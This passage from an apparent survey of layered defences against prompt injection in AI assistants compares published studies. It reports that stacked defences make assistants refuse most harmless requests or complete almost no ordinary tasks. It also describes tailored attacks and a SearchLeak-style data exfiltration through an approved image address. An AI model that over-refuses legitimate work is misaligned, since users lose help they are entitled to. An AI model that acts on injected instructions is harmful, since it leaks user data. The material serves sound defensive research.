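The three layers together gave more protection than independent layers would have, but the reason is unclear. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to direct and indirect attacks entering at different points and needing defences at each. If so, the pairing of screening and labelling should benefit most, but it did no better than the formula predicts.

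The paper also makes the stronger claim that the layers together reduce attack success by more than the sum of their separate effects, but its own figures contradict this. Separately, the three layers reduce attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, which adds up to 79.6, while together they reduce it by 60.1. The sum is also a poor standard, because no defence could remove more than the original 71.4 points.

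Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. The full system wrongly blocks 4.8% of harmless questions, while message screening alone blocks 5.1%. Adding layers should not lower this rate, because screening comes first and would block the same questions. The paper also describes collecting 2,240 attacks but reports 2,840 in its dataset. The study tested GPT-4o and two small open models, using attacks that did not adapt to the defence. It is reasonable evidence that layers at different points can complement each other, but 11.3% is not a reliable estimate for a current system.

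### Defences that interfere with each other

Every layer can also block or damage legitimate work, and a combination can do so in ways that none of its layers does alone. In *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences against indirect injection in 65 setups of one to four defences, along with an undefended assistant. They ran the assistant on Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the office tasks from AgentDojo, which CaMeL's developers also used.

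Two of the combinations show that an attack success rate can be misleading by itself. The smaller one puts markers around outside text and restricts which tools the assistant may use. The larger one marks untrusted text, cleans tool results with two programs and checks each proposed tool call against the user's task.

| Defences | Success of standard attacks | Success of tailored attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
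|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 14–18% | 80.0% |
| Two | 0.4% | 8.0% | 77.5% |
| Four | 0.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

The four defences stopped every standard attack, but mostly because the assistant did almost nothing. It completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. When the researchers tailored attacks to each combination of defences, the four did no better than the two. The undefended rate is a range because the tailored attacks differed between combinations.

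Chen and colleagues examined the 38 tasks that failed with all four defences. They traced 30 of the failures to interactions between defences and only 6 to a single defence, and could not classify the other 2. In related tests, they found several ways in which one defence spoils the input of the next:

- A defence added markers to a file's identifier, so the tool could not find the file.
- A user asked the assistant to copy the title "Help me" into another file. One defence added markers to the title, and the next removed "Help" because it looked like an instruction. The assistant wrote only "me".
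- A user asked the assistant to post an exact message, but a defence that paraphrases text had already changed the wording of the request.

The support firm could have the same problem if it marked text from tickets and the assistant copied an invoice number into a tool call along with its marker. The invoice tool would find nothing, so the assistant couldn't look up an ordinary bill for the user.

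Some of these conflicts can be fixed. Preserving information about where each piece of cleaned text came from raised the share of tasks that the four-defence combination completed from 5% to 35%, and standard attacks still never succeeded. Chen and colleagues also turned their findings into rules for combining defences and gave them to a coding assistant running GPT-6 Astra. On six combinations not used to develop the rules, the repaired systems completed every harmless task, compared with 85.4% when the assistant had only the defences' source code.

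Alotaibi and Ahmed found similar interactions among their seven safeguards. When they tested each safeguard separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

Combining defences can also help users. Under attack, Chen and colleagues' assistant completed 75.0% of its tasks with both markers and restricted tools, compared with 48.3% with markers alone and 52.9% with restricted tools alone. Across all the pairs they tested, attacks succeeded on average 1.7% of the time against pairs that combined a defence on text with a limit on tools or actions, and 7.1% of the time against pairs that only changed or filtered text. This agrees with Yang's finding that different kinds of checks complement each other, although the averages don't show how much of the benefit came from the limits on tools or actions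 alone.

### Layers or one strong boundary

Companies and security organisations generally recommend layers. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the layers that protect its Gemini assistant. Google trains the model to resist attacks, detects malicious instructions with classifiers and reminds the model of the user's task. It also removes outside images and suspicious links, and asks users to confirm risky actions. Google says it aims to make attacks more difficult and expensive, and to push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. In a follow-up, it writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

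OWASP similarly warns in its list of risks for language-model applications that it is "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention" (quoted in pidsec's *OWASP LLM01:2025*). If no defence can prevent every injection, it makes sense to have another behind it. Chen and colleagues note that OWASP and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both recommend layered defences for this kind of application.

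The opposing view is that one boundary enforced by code matters more than the number of layers. Aljumaily and colleagues found that adding prompt defences did not improve the worst case once a strong check on tool calls was in place. A firm that judges its security by the number of layers may also feel safe while leaving the main route of attack open, as in Darapaneni and colleagues' example of the unauthorised document request.

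Microsoft recommends layering defences and distinguishes probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It prefers deterministic defences for their "hard guarantees" and uses probabilistic ones where no guarantee is available, such as in detecting injections. Microsoft also says it designs its systems so that an injection that gets past the detectors should still not harm customers.

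These positions are closer than they appear, since Google's and Microsoft's layers both include limits in code. In practice, they differ on what to add next. For the support firm, a second injection detector would probably miss many of the same attacks as the first, and it wouldn't help if the refund tool lacked a tenant filter. The firm would gain more from the same effort by checking that every tool has a filter, then covering any exit routes that remain open.

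The probabilistic layers are still useful. The five model-based defences that Deep and colleagues tested lasted longer together than any did alone, and a refusal rule can cover requests that no programmer anticipated. Blocked attempts can also serve as a warning, and Ahmed and colleagues' design raises an alert when one conversation triggers several blocks in a short time.

A strong boundary can also make an assistant much less useful. Chen and colleagues tested CaMeL in their own setup, where it completed 30% of ordinary tasks and used almost five times as much text as the undefended assistant. Under attack, it never called a tool that changes anything, so it stayed safe but made none of the changes users had asked for. CaMeL's developers reported 77% of tasks completed, so the result evidently depends heavily on the model and the setup.

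A deterministic defence guarantees protection only where its code applies. Microsoft cites how it blocks data theft through images as an example, but in the SearchLeak attack, data left Copilot through an image address on an approved site.

Code-enforced layers can also fail together. Database credentials limited to one tenant are a useful backup if the tenant filter is missing, but both layers take the tenant's name from the login token. If the login service assigns an Alder user to Birch, neither layer will keep Birch's invoices from that user.
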